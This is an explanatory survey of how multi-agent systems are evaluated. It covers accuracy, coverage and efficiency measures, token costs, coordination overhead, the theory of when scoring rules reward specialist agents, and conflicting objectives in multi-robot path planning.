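# Measuring multi-agent systems: how accuracy, coverage and efficiency conflict, and how the task decides between them

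## What do accuracy, coverage and efficiency measure in a group of agents?

A multi-agent system, or team, is two or more agents that work in one environment and receive a score as a group. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and does it. It may be a robot in a warehouse or a bidding program in a market. In most research from 2025 and 2026, it is a large language model that can search the web, run code or call other software.

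People who compare teams of agents mostly use three kinds of measures. Accuracy is the share of answers, or of whole tasks, that the team got right. Coverage is the share of a wanted set (facts, places, problems) that the team found, visited or solved. Efficiency is what the team achieved relative to the resources it used. A team can do well on one measure and badly on another, so its ranking depends on which measure is used, and many comparisons report only one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) criticize existing evaluations of language-model teams for measuring only final accuracy and ignoring the overhead of coordination and how errors spread.

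### Who works with whom

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system by its agents, the environment they share, the pattern of communication between them and the policy that runs the system. A system with one agent counts as single-agent even if that agent uses tools and checks its own work. They distinguish four ways to arrange a team of agents.

Independent agents work without communicating and hand their results to an aggregator. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a lead agent divides the work among subagents, collects their results and can send them out for another round. In a decentralized team, all agents can message one another as equals, and they debate for several rounds to reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets subagents exchange some messages directly.

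How a team of agents is arranged affects which measures it scores well on. Suppose several agents search for the same list of names. An aggregator that joins their lists keeps every name they found, including the mistakes. A lead agent that keeps only the names most of them agree on drops many mistakes, but also drops any correct name that only one agent found.

### From what the agents did to a score

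A performance function is a rule for scoring what an agent or group did. For a single agent, the rule can be as simple as comparing its answer with the correct one. For a team, whoever writes the rule also has to decide whose output to count, how to combine those outputs, and whose resource use to include.

A group's accuracy can depend on how its answer is chosen. In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis and an early attempt to test groups of machines, Halmes (2013) simulated seven agents of unequal ability facing a hard problem with two possible answers. The weakest agent was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the best 69.3%. As a group, these same agents were right 68.1% of the time when they took a majority vote, 69.3% when everyone copied the best agent, and 58.4%, the average of the seven, when everyone copied whichever agent answered first.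 Halmes adds that a vote rarely does worse than the best member, and that it did so here because several members were close to guessing. After he replaced the weak agents with better ones, independent voting beat copying the best agent.

Halmes also tested groups on several problems at once, so the agents had to divide the work without a leader. They followed a rule modelled on how ants divide labour, which draws more agents to a problem when the group has recently done badly on it. The group's overall score was a weighted average of its accuracy on each problem. One proposal for choosing the weights, from the theory of machine intelligence, halves a problem's weight with every extra bit of complexity. Halmes doubted it because it gives nearly all the credit to the simplest problems, which means a group could ignore the hard ones with almost no effect on its score.

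Ability in these simulations is a number in a formula, so the simulations show how scoring rules behave, not how capable any real group is. Research on real groups has since made some progress. *Superminds Test* (2026) proposes structured tasks that isolate different levels of capability in societies of AI agents, instead of judging the societies by how socially active they look.

A team can use resources on the lead agent's planning, the subagents' failed attempts, reading one another's messages and a final check. A measure that omits any of these overstates the team's efficiency.

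### Ten suppliers

Suppose ten firms make a certain part, and a buyer wants all their names. Team A returns 4 names, all correct. Team B returns 12 names, of which 9 are correct, and costs three times as much as Team A.

Precision is the share of returned items that are right. Recall is the share of wanted items that the team returned. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

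| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Names returned | 4 | 12 |
| Correct names | 4 | 9 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Complete list with no errors | no | no |
| Cost, in units | 1 | 3 |
| Correct names per unit of cost | 4 | 3 |

Team A has higher precision and finds more correct names per unit of cost, while Team B has higher recall and a higher F1 score. Which team is better depends on what the buyer needs the list for.

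Accuracy hardly distinguishes the teams when the task is to produce a list. The University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020), a lecture on information retrieval, gives the example of a search engine that returns nothing. If 98% of documents are irrelevant to a query, that engine classifies 98% of the documents correctly. Likewise, if the buyer's trade directory holds 1,000 firms, Team A classifies 99.4% of them correctly and Team B 99.6%, while a team that listed no firms would get 99.0%. Precision and recall avoid this problem by leaving out firms that the buyer did not want and the team did not list.

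The harmonic mean prevents a system from scoring well on precision or recall alone. The University of North Carolina teaches this with two extreme systems. One returns a single relevant document and has perfect precision but almost no recall, while the other returns the entire collection and has the reverse. A team that returned all 1,000 firms would have 100% recall and 1% precision. The ordinary average of those is 50.5%, but the harmonic mean is only 2%.

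Giving precision and recall equal weight, as F1 does, is still a judgement. The more general formula in the Mannheim lecture lets the user set the weights. With these numbers, Team A scores higher than Team B once precision has more than about 81% of the weight. A buyer who must send an inspector to every firm on the list might well want a weight that high.

The strict success rate is the share of tasks that a team completed with no errors or omissions. It measures accuracy over whole tasks, and both teams score zero on it here. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 difficult search questions, many of which ask for a complete list. It ranks agents by F1 and also counts "fully correct" answers, much as the WideSearch benchmark counts fully correct tables. Its other labels are coarser than F1. Team A and Team B would both be "partially correct", although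 one found 4 suppliers and the other 9. A team that named all ten plus three wrong firms would be labelled "correct with extraneous answers", which Gupta and colleagues treat as a sign of hedging.

For questions with a single right answer, Gupta and colleagues equate F1 with accuracy, which requires a special rule. An agent that answers "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has 50% precision and 100% recall, so the formula alone would give it an F1 of 0.67, but they count the answer as a failure.

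They also grade only the final list, so if a subagent finds the tenth supplier but the lead agent leaves it out, the team gets no credit for it.

### Three things called coverage

Recall is coverage in its first sense, the share of a known set of items that the team found. Measuring it requires knowing the full set beforehand, which is easy in an invented example but takes a lot of work in a real benchmark. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had three reviewers research each question without seeing the reference answer, and then resolved the disagreements.

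For robots, coverage usually refers to space. Halmes mentions projects that send swarms of simple robots to search for survivors after a disaster, with flying robots suited to large areas. In such a search, coverage is the share of the area that at least one robot has visited. If four robots each search 30 squares of a 100-square grid, they make 120 searches. If 40 of those repeat a square that a robot has already searched, the team has covered 80% of the area. Coverage does not directly measure how many survivors the robots find, since a team could cover 80% of the area and find all of them or none.

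Researchers who run a model many times on the same problems use the word for the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) calculates that if each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. At p = 0.1, fifty attempts give 99.5%. These figures hold only if p is the success rate on the problem in question, not an average across problems. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 0.3, but its coverage stays at 30% however many copies run. A best-of-k score, which takes the best of k attempts, also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt is best.

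Whichever sense of coverage is meant, an item counts once no matter how many agents find it. If two subagents find the same supplier, both use resources but together they add only one name. Such duplication is the main way adding agents raises cost without raising coverage, and it can't be detected from a coverage score alone.

### What the team spent

Correct names per unit of cost is a simple measure of efficiency, but like any ratio it can mislead. A team that found one supplier for a tenth of a unit would score 10, well ahead of Team A and Team B, but the buyer would have only one supplier. The ratio also doesn't define a unit of cost.

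Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) separates input tokens, tokens that agents send one another, and output tokens. In a team these categories overlap, since one agent's output becomes another's input. If an agent sends a report to five colleagues, its tokens are written once and read five times. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) counts the tokens that agents write, adding up every agent's reasoning and output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, measure resource use mainly by the tokens that agents read, counting the full prompt an agent receives at each call. The same team could therefore look efficient by only one of these counts.

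Zhang and colleagues also tracked the tokens that pass between agents, and found that this number can barely change while the number of tokens the agents read (prompt tokens) rises. They tested AgentPrune, a method that removes communication links to save money, on a team of six agents solving school mathematics problems. The method removed several links but added a final agent that reads what all the others wrote. Traffic between agents rose by only about 20 tokens per question, but prompt tokens rose by about 2,800 from a base of 11,900, and accuracy fell by 0.84 percentage points. The experiments used small models, and a stronger model might respond differently to the pruning, but the extra reading comes from the design and not from the model's size.

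In the same experiment, a single agent solved 89.8% of the problems, using about 70 prompt tokens per problem. The unpruned team of six solved 94.6% and used roughly 170 times as many prompt tokens. Whether a gain of about five percentage points justifies the extra tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

The cost of a task generally rises with the number of tokens used, but it also depends on how they divide between input and output. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) computes it as input tokens times their price plus output tokens times theirs. If input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5, a team that reads 900,000 tokens and writes 100,000 costs $1.40, while a team that reads 500,000 and writes 500,000 costs $3.00. The survey also recommends reporting cost per successful completion, which includes the money spent on failed attempts.

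Messages and turns measure the effort of coordination more directly. Kim and colleagues count messages per reasoning turn, and they define overhead as the extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent. They found overheads of 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized ones and 515% for hybrids. One of their efficiency measures divides a team's success rate by its relative number of turns, which penalizes extra turns heavily. At 515% overhead a hybrid team takes 6.15 times as many turns as a single agent, so even a hybrid that never failed would score about 0.16, and a single agent that succeeded more than about 16% of the time would beat it. This measure will almost never favor a hybrid, and it may not matter to someone who only needs the task done.

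Elapsed time can change independently of all these measures. If five subagents each work for ten minutes at the same time, they use fifty minutes of machine time, but the user waits ten minutes plus whatever time the lead agent needs. Working in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens used. Some tasks can also take much longer than the typical one, which is why *AI Agent Systems* calls for both the median time and the time within which 95% of tasks finish.

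### When neither team is better

*A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* treats efficiency as a profile of task completion, time to answer and tokens, rather than a single number. A profile shows trade-offs that a ratio can hide, but profiles are harder to rank. They are usually compared using the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

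Suppose a third team, Team C, joins the supplier example. It returns 6 names, of which 3 are correct, and costs 2 units. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 30%. Team A is more precise, finds more suppliers and costs less, so Team C is off the frontier and the buyer can rule it out. Teams A and B both stay on the frontier because Team A has better precision and a lower cost, while Team B has better recall.

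Which teams are on the frontier depends on which measures someone chose to record. If only recall matters, Team B is the only team on it. If time matters too and Team C is the fastest of the three, Team C is back on the frontier despite losing on everything else. The frontier also doesn't rank the teams on it. To prefer Team B to Team A, the buyer has to decide that five more suppliers are worth two more units of cost and the trouble of removing three wrong names.

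## How does the formula for team success decide which team looks best?

To choose between Team A and Team B, the buyer needed a rule for combining each team's results into one score. Such a rule can also determine, before any agent starts work, whether a team of specialists can outscore a team whose members all behave alike. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, proved when this can happen in a simple model where agents divide their effort among several tasks, then tested the results on simulated agents that learn by trial and error.

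### Scoring each task, then the team

The model has N agents and M tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort to divide among the tasks, so it might spend 0.75 on one task and 0.25 on another. An inner aggregator turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task. An outer aggregator turns the M task scores into the team's score. With T for the inner aggregator and U for the outer one,

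team score = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

The usual choice at both levels is a plain sum. Amir and colleagues examine the minimum, the mean and the maximum as alternatives.

Economists had already studied such rules for combining people's contributions to a shared good. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasted the usual sum with a "weakest-link" rule, where only the smallest contribution counts, and a "best-shot" rule, where only the largest does. The weakest-link rule tends to apply when each person can veto the result, and the best-shot rule when there is one great prize that anyone's effort might win. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city under attack, whose safety may depend on the total work put into its wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if it has several walls, on the height of the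 highest one.

Amir and colleagues use the model to compare two best scores. One is the highest score a team can reach if all its members must divide their effort in the same way (a homogeneous team). The other is the highest score it can reach if each member may choose its own division (a heterogeneous team). The difference is the heterogeneity gain:

heterogeneity gain = best heterogeneous score − best homogeneous score

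In theory the gain is never negative, because a team that is free to specialize is also free not to.

### Three robots and three sites

Suppose three robots have a day to inspect three sites. A site's score is the largest share of the day that any one robot spent there (inner maximum), and the team's score is the average of the site scores (outer mean).

If every robot spends a third of the day at each site, each site scores 1/3, and so does the team. If all three robots spend the whole day at the same site, that site scores 1 and the others 0, which again averages to 1/3. Any plan that all three robots follow gives the same team score, because the shares of time in the plan add up to 1. If the robots specialize instead, with one at each site all day, every site scores 1 and so does the team, a gain of 2/3.

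With M tasks and at least M agents, the gain under this rule is (M − 1)/M. With fewer agents, the gain is smaller. Two robots could fully inspect only two of the three sites, for a score of 2/3 and a gain of 1/3.

If the outer rule stays a mean, changing the inner rule can change how the specialists compare with the robots that split their day evenly. Under an inner mean, both teams score 1/3. Under an inner minimum, a site's score is set by the robot that spent the least time there, as if all three robots had to approve each inspection. The specialists then score 0, because for every site, two of the three robots never visited it, while the even splitters still score 1/3. Both teams give each site one full day of robot time, so whether the specialists win, tie or lose depends on how the inner rule counts that time.

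The gain under the inner minimum is zero rather than negative because a team that is free to specialize can still match an evenly split team by splitting its own effort evenly.

The outer rule matters too. With an outer maximum, only the best site counts, so all three robots can go to the same site and score 1 under any of the three inner rules. Identical robots can do this as well as any others, so the team gains nothing from specializing.

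### The nine combinations

Amir and colleagues worked out the gain for every pairing of minimum, mean and maximum. They covered continuous effort, which an agent can divide among tasks in any proportion, and discrete effort, where each agent must choose one task. The continuous formulas assume at least as many agents as tasks.

| Outer rule | Inner rule | The goal in ordinary words | Gain, continuous effort | Gain, discrete effort |
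|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | Every site needs one visitor | (M − 1)/M | 1 if N ≥ M, otherwise 0 |
| Mean | Maximum | Visit as many sites as possible | (M − 1)/M | (the smaller of M and N, minus 1)/M |
| Minimum | Mean | Leave no site short of staff | 0 | N/M rounded down, divided by N |
| Mean | Mean | All work counts equally, wherever it is | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | Minimum | Everyone must work at every site | 0 | 0 |
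| Mean | Minimum | Work at a site counts only if everyone shares in it | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | Maximum | Someone must reach some site | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | Mean | Get as many agents as possible to one site | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | Minimum | Everyone must agree on one site | 0 | 0 |

Two of these goals resemble measures that benchmarks already use. With discrete effort, "visit as many sites as possible" is coverage in the sense used for robots. "Every site needs one visitor" is closer to the strict success rate, because one missed site reduces the score to zero.

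The two columns of gains differ because identical agents that can't divide their effort all end up in the same place. When every site needs a visitor, three identical robots score 1/3 if they can split their day and 0 if they can't. Specialists score 1 in both cases, so their gain over identical robots rises from 2/3 to 1.

The same restriction creates a gain from specialists when the goal is to "leave no site short of staff". Identical robots that can split their day spread themselves evenly and score 1/3, the same as one specialist per site, so specialists add nothing. If each robot must pick one site, identical robots all pick the same one, and the team scores 0 because two sites get nobody. One specialist per site still scores 1/3, so the gain is 1/3. The team benefits from specialists here only because it has no other way to spread out.

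These figures assume that identical agents make identical choices. Three robots that each pick a site at random share a policy but often go to different sites. On average they would visit 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the sites, which would cut the specialists' advantage from 0.67 to about 0.30 when the goal is to visit as many sites as possible.

### Concentrated and even effort

To cover more than nine cases, Amir and colleagues needed a way to say that one division of effort is more unequal than another, and they used majorization. If two lists of numbers have the same total and are sorted from largest to smallest, the first majorizes the second when its largest number is at least as large as the other's, its two largest add up to at least as much, and so on down the list. So (1, 0, 0) majorizes (½, ½, 0), which majorizes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). When one list majorizes another, shifting effort from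 those who give more to those who give less turns the first into the second.

An aggregator is Schur-convex if it never gives the more unequal list a lower score, and Schur-concave if it never gives that list a higher one. The maximum is Schur-convex and the minimum is Schur-concave. The mean is both, since it depends only on the total. An aggregator is strictly Schur-convex if it always scores the more unequal list higher, unless the two lists contain the same numbers in a different order.

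Many aggregators apply a function to each agent's effort and add up the results. Such an aggregator is Schur-convex if the function is convex (curves upward) and Schur-concave if it is concave (curves downward). Squaring is convex. It gives a score of 1 when one agent spends a full day at a site, but only 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 when three agents each spend a third of a day there, so it suits work that takes long concentration. The square root is concave and gives 1 for the full day and about 1.73 for the three thirds, so it suits work where each agent's first hour is the most useful.

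The three main theorems all assume at least two agents and two tasks.

Theorem 3.1 applies when every inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer aggregator rises whenever any task score rises. The gain is then positive, unless every best plan for identical agents puts all their effort into a single task.

The proof rearranges effort without changing how much each task receives. Suppose the best plan for three identical agents is to split their time evenly between two tasks, so that each task receives 1.5 units. Two of the agents could instead work full-time on different tasks while the third still splits its time. Each task would still receive 1.5 units, but as (1, ½, 0) instead of (½, ½, ½). Both task scores would rise, and so would the team's score. The theorem needs its exception because there would be nothing to rearrange if all the agents were already working full-time on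 the same task.

In the opposite case, where every inner aggregator is Schur-concave, Theorem 3.2 shows that the gain is zero whatever the outer aggregator. For any plan, giving every agent the average effort on each task makes the agents behave alike. Each task still receives the same total effort, and no task score falls.

Under Theorem 3.3, the gain is zero if the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the task scores meet three conditions: they are never negative, a task that nobody works on scores zero, and the scores add up to the same total however the agents divide their effort. Such an aggregator gives its highest score when one task holds the whole total, which identical agents can achieve by all working on that task.

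An inner maximum breaks the condition of a fixed total, because the site scores add up to 1 for identical robots and to 3 for specialists. Adding the squares of the site scores is a strictly Schur-convex outer rule, but under it identical robots still score at most 1 and specialists score 3. An outer rule that prefers unequal scores therefore doesn't eliminate the gain by itself.

Theorem 3.1 does not fully cover the maximum, which is Schur-convex but not strictly so. For example, the maximum is the same for (1, 1, 0) and (1, ½, ½). The table's gains for the inner maximum therefore come from working through each case.

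### Why the two levels pull in opposite directions

A convex inner rule rewards concentrated effort on each task, so one full-time worker is better than three part-timers. A concave outer rule rewards even scores across tasks, so neglecting any task hurts the team's score. Identical agents can't satisfy both rules, because they either all concentrate on the same task or all divide their effort among the tasks. Agents that specialize in different tasks can satisfy both.

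For example, suppose each site's score is the sum of the robots' squared efforts there. If the outer rule adds the site scores, three robots score 3 whether they work together at one site or at separate sites, so specializing gains nothing. This is the exception in Theorem 3.1. If the outer rule adds the square roots of the site scores, three robots at separate sites still score 3, but robots that all divide their effort the same way score only √3, about 1.73, whatever the division.

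Amir and colleagues also apply the theory to two games that researchers often use. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels divide their troops among battlefields against a fixed opponent, and the team wins a battlefield if its combined force there is larger. Only the total matters, so colonels with different plans have no advantage over colonels who all follow the same plan. Different plans would help if troops from different colonels fought less well together, because the inner rule would then favor concentration.

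In the other game, level-based foraging, agents collect food on a grid. A level-1 item needs one agent standing on it. Three identical agents that all go to the same cell collect one item per step, while three that spread out can collect three. If every item needs two agents, six agents working in pairs have the same advantage over six that all go to the same cell.

### Tests with agents that learn

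The theory compares the best possible plans, but real agents may not find them. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams by reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behavior to earn more reward. In some teams all the agents shared a neural network, while in others each agent had its own.

The simplest test was a one-step game in which the agents saw nothing and chose how to divide their effort. With four agents and four tasks, the theory gives a gain of 0.75 for continuous effort when the inner rule is the maximum and the outer rule is the minimum or the mean. The trained teams reached 0.69 and 0.72. With discrete effort, the three positive gains exactly matched the predictions of 1, 0.75 and 0.25.

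In larger games, learning separately put teams at a disadvantage. With eight agents, eight tasks and a goal that required all agents to agree on one task, the predicted gain is zero. But teams with separate networks scored 0.75 less than teams with a shared network, on a scale where the best possible score is 1. Eight separate learners took longer to settle on the same choice, and Amir and colleagues report that further training moved the difference toward zero. A developer who could train only for a fixed time would still have seen the separate networks do worse.

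In the goal-capture test, agents moved around a plane toward two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depended on its distance from that goal. The gain from giving agents separate networks instead of a shared one was 0.21 when every goal needed a visitor and 0.12 when the score was the average over goals. It was about zero or slightly negative for the other seven scoring combinations. When every goal needed a visitor, agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks each went to a different goal.

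Tag was harder, because two chasers had to catch two escapees among obstacles and earned nothing until they succeeded. Effort was discrete, since a chaser had either caught an escapee or not, so the theory predicted a gain for three combinations. All three had one. The largest, 3.47, came when both escapees had to be caught for the team to score. (Gains here can exceed 1 because the team earned its reward at every time step.)

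A tag game with eight chasers and three escapees gave weaker support. Amir and colleagues tried only five combinations because the runs took a lot of computation. The two combinations where they expected a gain produced gaps of 1.24 and 0.11, and the three controls produced gaps between −0.20 and −3.71. The signs fit the prediction, but the best plans would tie in the control with the −3.71 gap, so difficulty in learning can outweigh any effect of the scoring rule.

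In a football drill, one agent tried to score while its teammate blocked an opponent. Although only part of the reward had the form the theory requires, the theory still predicted which versions favored different behavior.

### Searching for a rule that favors specialists

Amir and colleagues also developed an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that looks for the scoring rule that maximizes the gain. It runs a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same simulated world and measures the difference in their rewards. It then adjusts the scoring rule's parameters to widen that difference, trains both teams further and repeats. The simulator is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in a parameter would affect the difference.

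In goal capture, HetGPS controlled one parameter for the inner rule and one for the outer rule. Each parameter moves its rule smoothly from the minimum through the mean to the maximum. Starting with both parameters at the mean, HetGPS moved the inner rule toward the maximum and the outer rule toward the minimum, as the theory predicts. It did the same in three runs that started with both parameters set the wrong way. The search added about 25% to the training time.

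This is good evidence for the theory, though HetGPS searched only two parameters, in families of rules that Amir and colleagues had picked because the theory applies to them. It is still unclear whether HetGPS can discover unexpected kinds of tasks. It can also run in the other direction and find rules under which a shared network is good enough. The result is less welcome for benchmark designers, because adjusting the scoring rule alone gave one kind of team a clear advantage, while the agents' abilities and the map stayed the same.

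### Identical agents that behave differently

The theorems are about how agents behave, and agents with the same network can behave differently if they observe different things. Amir and colleagues showed this by giving agents with a shared network a sensor that detected nearby teammates. As the sensor's range grew, the gain from separate networks shrank and eventually disappeared, because the agents could see where their teammates were going and choose another goal. By the same logic, five copies of one language model count as a heterogeneous team if a lead agent gives each copy a different part of the work.

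A robot that works out its role from what it senses can get the role wrong when its readings are wrong. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) found in simulations and with real robots that teams with a shared network coped less well with noise than teams with separate networks, even when the robots within each team had learned to play different roles.

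Amir and colleagues compare teams by what each agent does. The more recent *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes measuring the variety of behaviors a team can draw on, regardless of which agent performs them. Agents could then change roles when the task or the team changes.

### What the model leaves out

The aggregators are symmetric, so swapping two agents or two tasks never changes the score. The model therefore treats all agents as equally able and all tasks as equally important. This isolates the effect of the scoring rule, but it excludes teams that mix strong and weak language models, which other researchers have tested directly. The model also can't replace experiments such as those in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026).

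Differences between agents can change which team size looks best. In Varian's model, people choose their own effort, and some find effort more burdensome than others do. Adding people makes the system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends only on the smallest effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome.

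Effort in the model is a single number, and more of it never lowers the score. Measures that penalize mistakes therefore don't fit the model easily. Precision, for example, falls when the supplier list includes a wrong name. The model also has no penalty for coordination, so a heterogeneity gain doesn't reflect the extra turns that Kim and colleagues measured in teams of language-model agents.

A positive gain means only that a better division of labor exists. The agents still have to learn it and be able to carry it out in their environment. Amir and colleagues do not settle how the environment affects the value of specializing. If two sites are too far apart for one robot to reach both in a day, the team may need robots that behave differently even under a scoring rule that gives specialists no advantage.

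## Can one plan be best on every measure?

Amir and colleagues compared teams under one scoring rule at a time. People who run a team often care about two measures at once, and sometimes no plan is best on both.

Suppose robots A and B have two jobs to do, X and Y, and each robot must take one. Robot A needs 1 hour for X and 4 for Y. Robot B needs 4 hours for X and 6 for Y.

| Assignment | Robot-hours | Both jobs done |
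|---|---|---|
| A does X, B does Y | 1 + 6 = 7 | hour 6 |
| A does Y, B does X | 4 + 4 = 8 | hour 4 |

Someone who rents the robots by the hour would choose the 7-hour assignment, but a truck leaving at hour 5 would require the other one. Robot A is faster at both jobs, but it saves 3 hours on X and only 2 on Y. The cheaper plan therefore uses A on X and leaves Y, the longer job, to the slower robot.

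If A could do both jobs, it would finish at hour 5 and use 5 robot-hours, which beats the 7-hour assignment on both measures. Splitting the jobs can still get them done an hour sooner but uses 3 more robot-hours, so the two measures still conflict.

### Robots that get in each other's way

The time at which the last robot finishes is the makespan. (In a team of language-model agents, the critical path sets a lower limit on it.) Makespan is one of four objectives that Yu and LaValle (2015), in *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, studied for robots that share a map. Each robot has a starting point and a goal. At every time step it moves to a neighboring point or waits. Two robots can't occupy the same point or swap places along the same edge. A planner may try to minimize:

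- the makespan, which is the step at which the last robot arrives
- the sum of arrival times, which adds up the steps at which the robots arrive
- the total distance, which counts every move but no waiting
- the maximum distance, which is the most moves that any one robot makes

Yu and LaValle use three robots on a loop to show that the makespan and the sum of arrival times can conflict. The robots can't pass one another, so they must all go the same way round. One stretch of the loop has an adjustable length x. If the robots go clockwise, their arrival times sum to 2x + 3 and the makespan is x + 1. If they go counterclockwise, the sum is x + 12 and the makespan is x + 4. When x = 10, going clockwise gives the shorter makespan (11 rather than 14), but going counterclockwise gives the smaller sum (22 rather than 23).

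| Direction | Arrival times | Sum | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1, 11, 11 | 23 | 11 |
| Counterclockwise | 14, 4, 4 | 22 | 14 |

The counterclockwise plan sends one robot almost all the way round the loop so that the other two have short trips. The clockwise plan always finishes 3 steps sooner, but its sum of arrival times is higher, and the gap grows as the loop gets longer. At x = 100, the sum is 203 for the clockwise plan, compared with 112 for the counterclockwise plan.

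No robot waits on the loop, so each robot's arrival time equals the distance it travels. The same example shows that total distance can conflict with maximum distance or makespan, and the sum of arrival times can conflict with maximum distance.

Time and distance conflict when robots have to queue. In another of Yu and LaValle's examples, four robots can use a short passage one after another, or take a slightly longer way round. If all four use the passage, each travels 3 steps, but they arrive at steps 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the last robot goes round, it travels 4 steps and arrives at step 4. This raises the total distance from 12 to 13 and the longest individual trip from 3 steps to 4, but it lowers the sum of arrival times from 18 to 16 and the makespan from 6 to 5.

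Together, the two maps cover all six pairs of objectives. Yu and LaValle conclude that, for every pair, there are maps on which no single plan minimizes both objectives. On other maps, one plan is best on several objectives, for example when the robots never meet.

### Why even one objective is hard

Choosing a single objective removes the conflict, but finding the best plan may still take too long. Yu and LaValle proved that minimizing any one of the four objectives is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

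Their proof for the two time objectives converts a logic problem called 3SAT into a map. The problem is to decide whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₃ is false", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

For each variable, the map has an upper and a lower corridor, and one robot that must cross from left to right through either of them. Taking the lower corridor stands for "true" and leaves the upper one free. Each clause also has a robot, which must travel from right to left through one of three corridors, one for each of its conditions. Robots moving in opposite directions can't pass each other in a corridor, so a clause robot gets through without delay only if a variable robot has left one of those three free.

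If the puzzle has m clauses, every robot needs at least m + 2 steps, and all of them can arrive at step m + 2 only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that always found the plan with the smallest makespan, or the smallest sum of arrival times, would therefore solve every such puzzle. In these maps, a plan that gets every robot there at step m + 2 is best on both objectives, so the difficulty doesn't come from a conflict between them.

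Much of the difficulty comes from robots that need to go in opposite directions. If any robot may take any goal, two robots that meet head-on can exchange goals, and fast methods can find the plan with the best time. The problem becomes NP-hard again when there are two groups of robots that can exchange goals only within their own group. *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* (2015) extends the hardness results to maps that can be drawn flat without crossing edges, such as an ordinary floor plan.

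NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Yu and LaValle report that their algorithms find optimal or nearly optimal plans for hundreds of robots in difficult settings.

### The same contest with two winners

The 2021 CG:SHOP Challenge, a contest in computational geometry, scored entrants separately on makespan and total distance, using the same 203 problems for both. An entrant's score on each problem was the best value anyone had submitted divided by the entrant's own value, so the highest possible total was 203. *Computing Coordinated Motion Plans for Robot Swarms* (Fekete, Keldenich and colleagues, 2021) gives the results for the three leading entrants.

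| Entrant | Makespan score | Problems with the best makespan | Distance score | Problems with the best distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadoks | 202.9 | 202 | 180.5 | 0 |
| UNIST | 174.0 | 14 | 191.8 | 120 |
| gitastrophe | 159.5 | 24 | 198.5 | 57 |

The order of the three reverses when the objective changes. Entrants could submit a different plan for each objective, so this compares their methods and where they put their effort. *Shadoks Approach to Low-Makespan Coordinated Motion Planning* (Crombez, da Fonseca and colleagues, 2021) describes the Shadoks team's method, which was built specifically to reduce makespan. The gitastrophe team started from a good plan and improved it by local search, whatever the objective, as described in *Coordinated Motion Planning Through Randomized k-Opt* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and colleagues, 2021).

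Even on distance alone, the winner depends on how the 203 results are combined. UNIST had the best plan on more than twice as many problems as gitastrophe, but gitastrophe did much better on the largest problems and got the higher score. Adding the makespan and distance scores gives the same order as makespan alone, with Shadoks at 383.4, UNIST at 365.8 and gitastrophe at 358.0. (Fekete and colleagues print 401.4 for Shadoks, which is its makespan score plus gitastrophe's distance score. The order is the same either way.)

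Researchers also differ over which objective matters most. When each agent has a single goal, the benchmark *POGEMA* (2024) records both the makespan and the sum of arrival times, usually called the sum of costs. *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods* (2026) uses the sum of costs as its main measure and makespan and computing time as secondary ones. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) describes the sum of costs as total path length, which is the same quantity only if waiting counts as part of the path. A planner can also return several plans from the Pareto frontier and let the user choose, as in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding Based on Two-Stage Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026).

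### Why warehouses count completed tasks

A warehouse robot that finishes one task gets another. Choe (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* that such a system never reaches a state where every goal is complete. There is no last arrival to define a makespan, and the sum of arrival times keeps growing for as long as the warehouse runs. Researchers instead use throughput, usually the average number of goals completed per time step.

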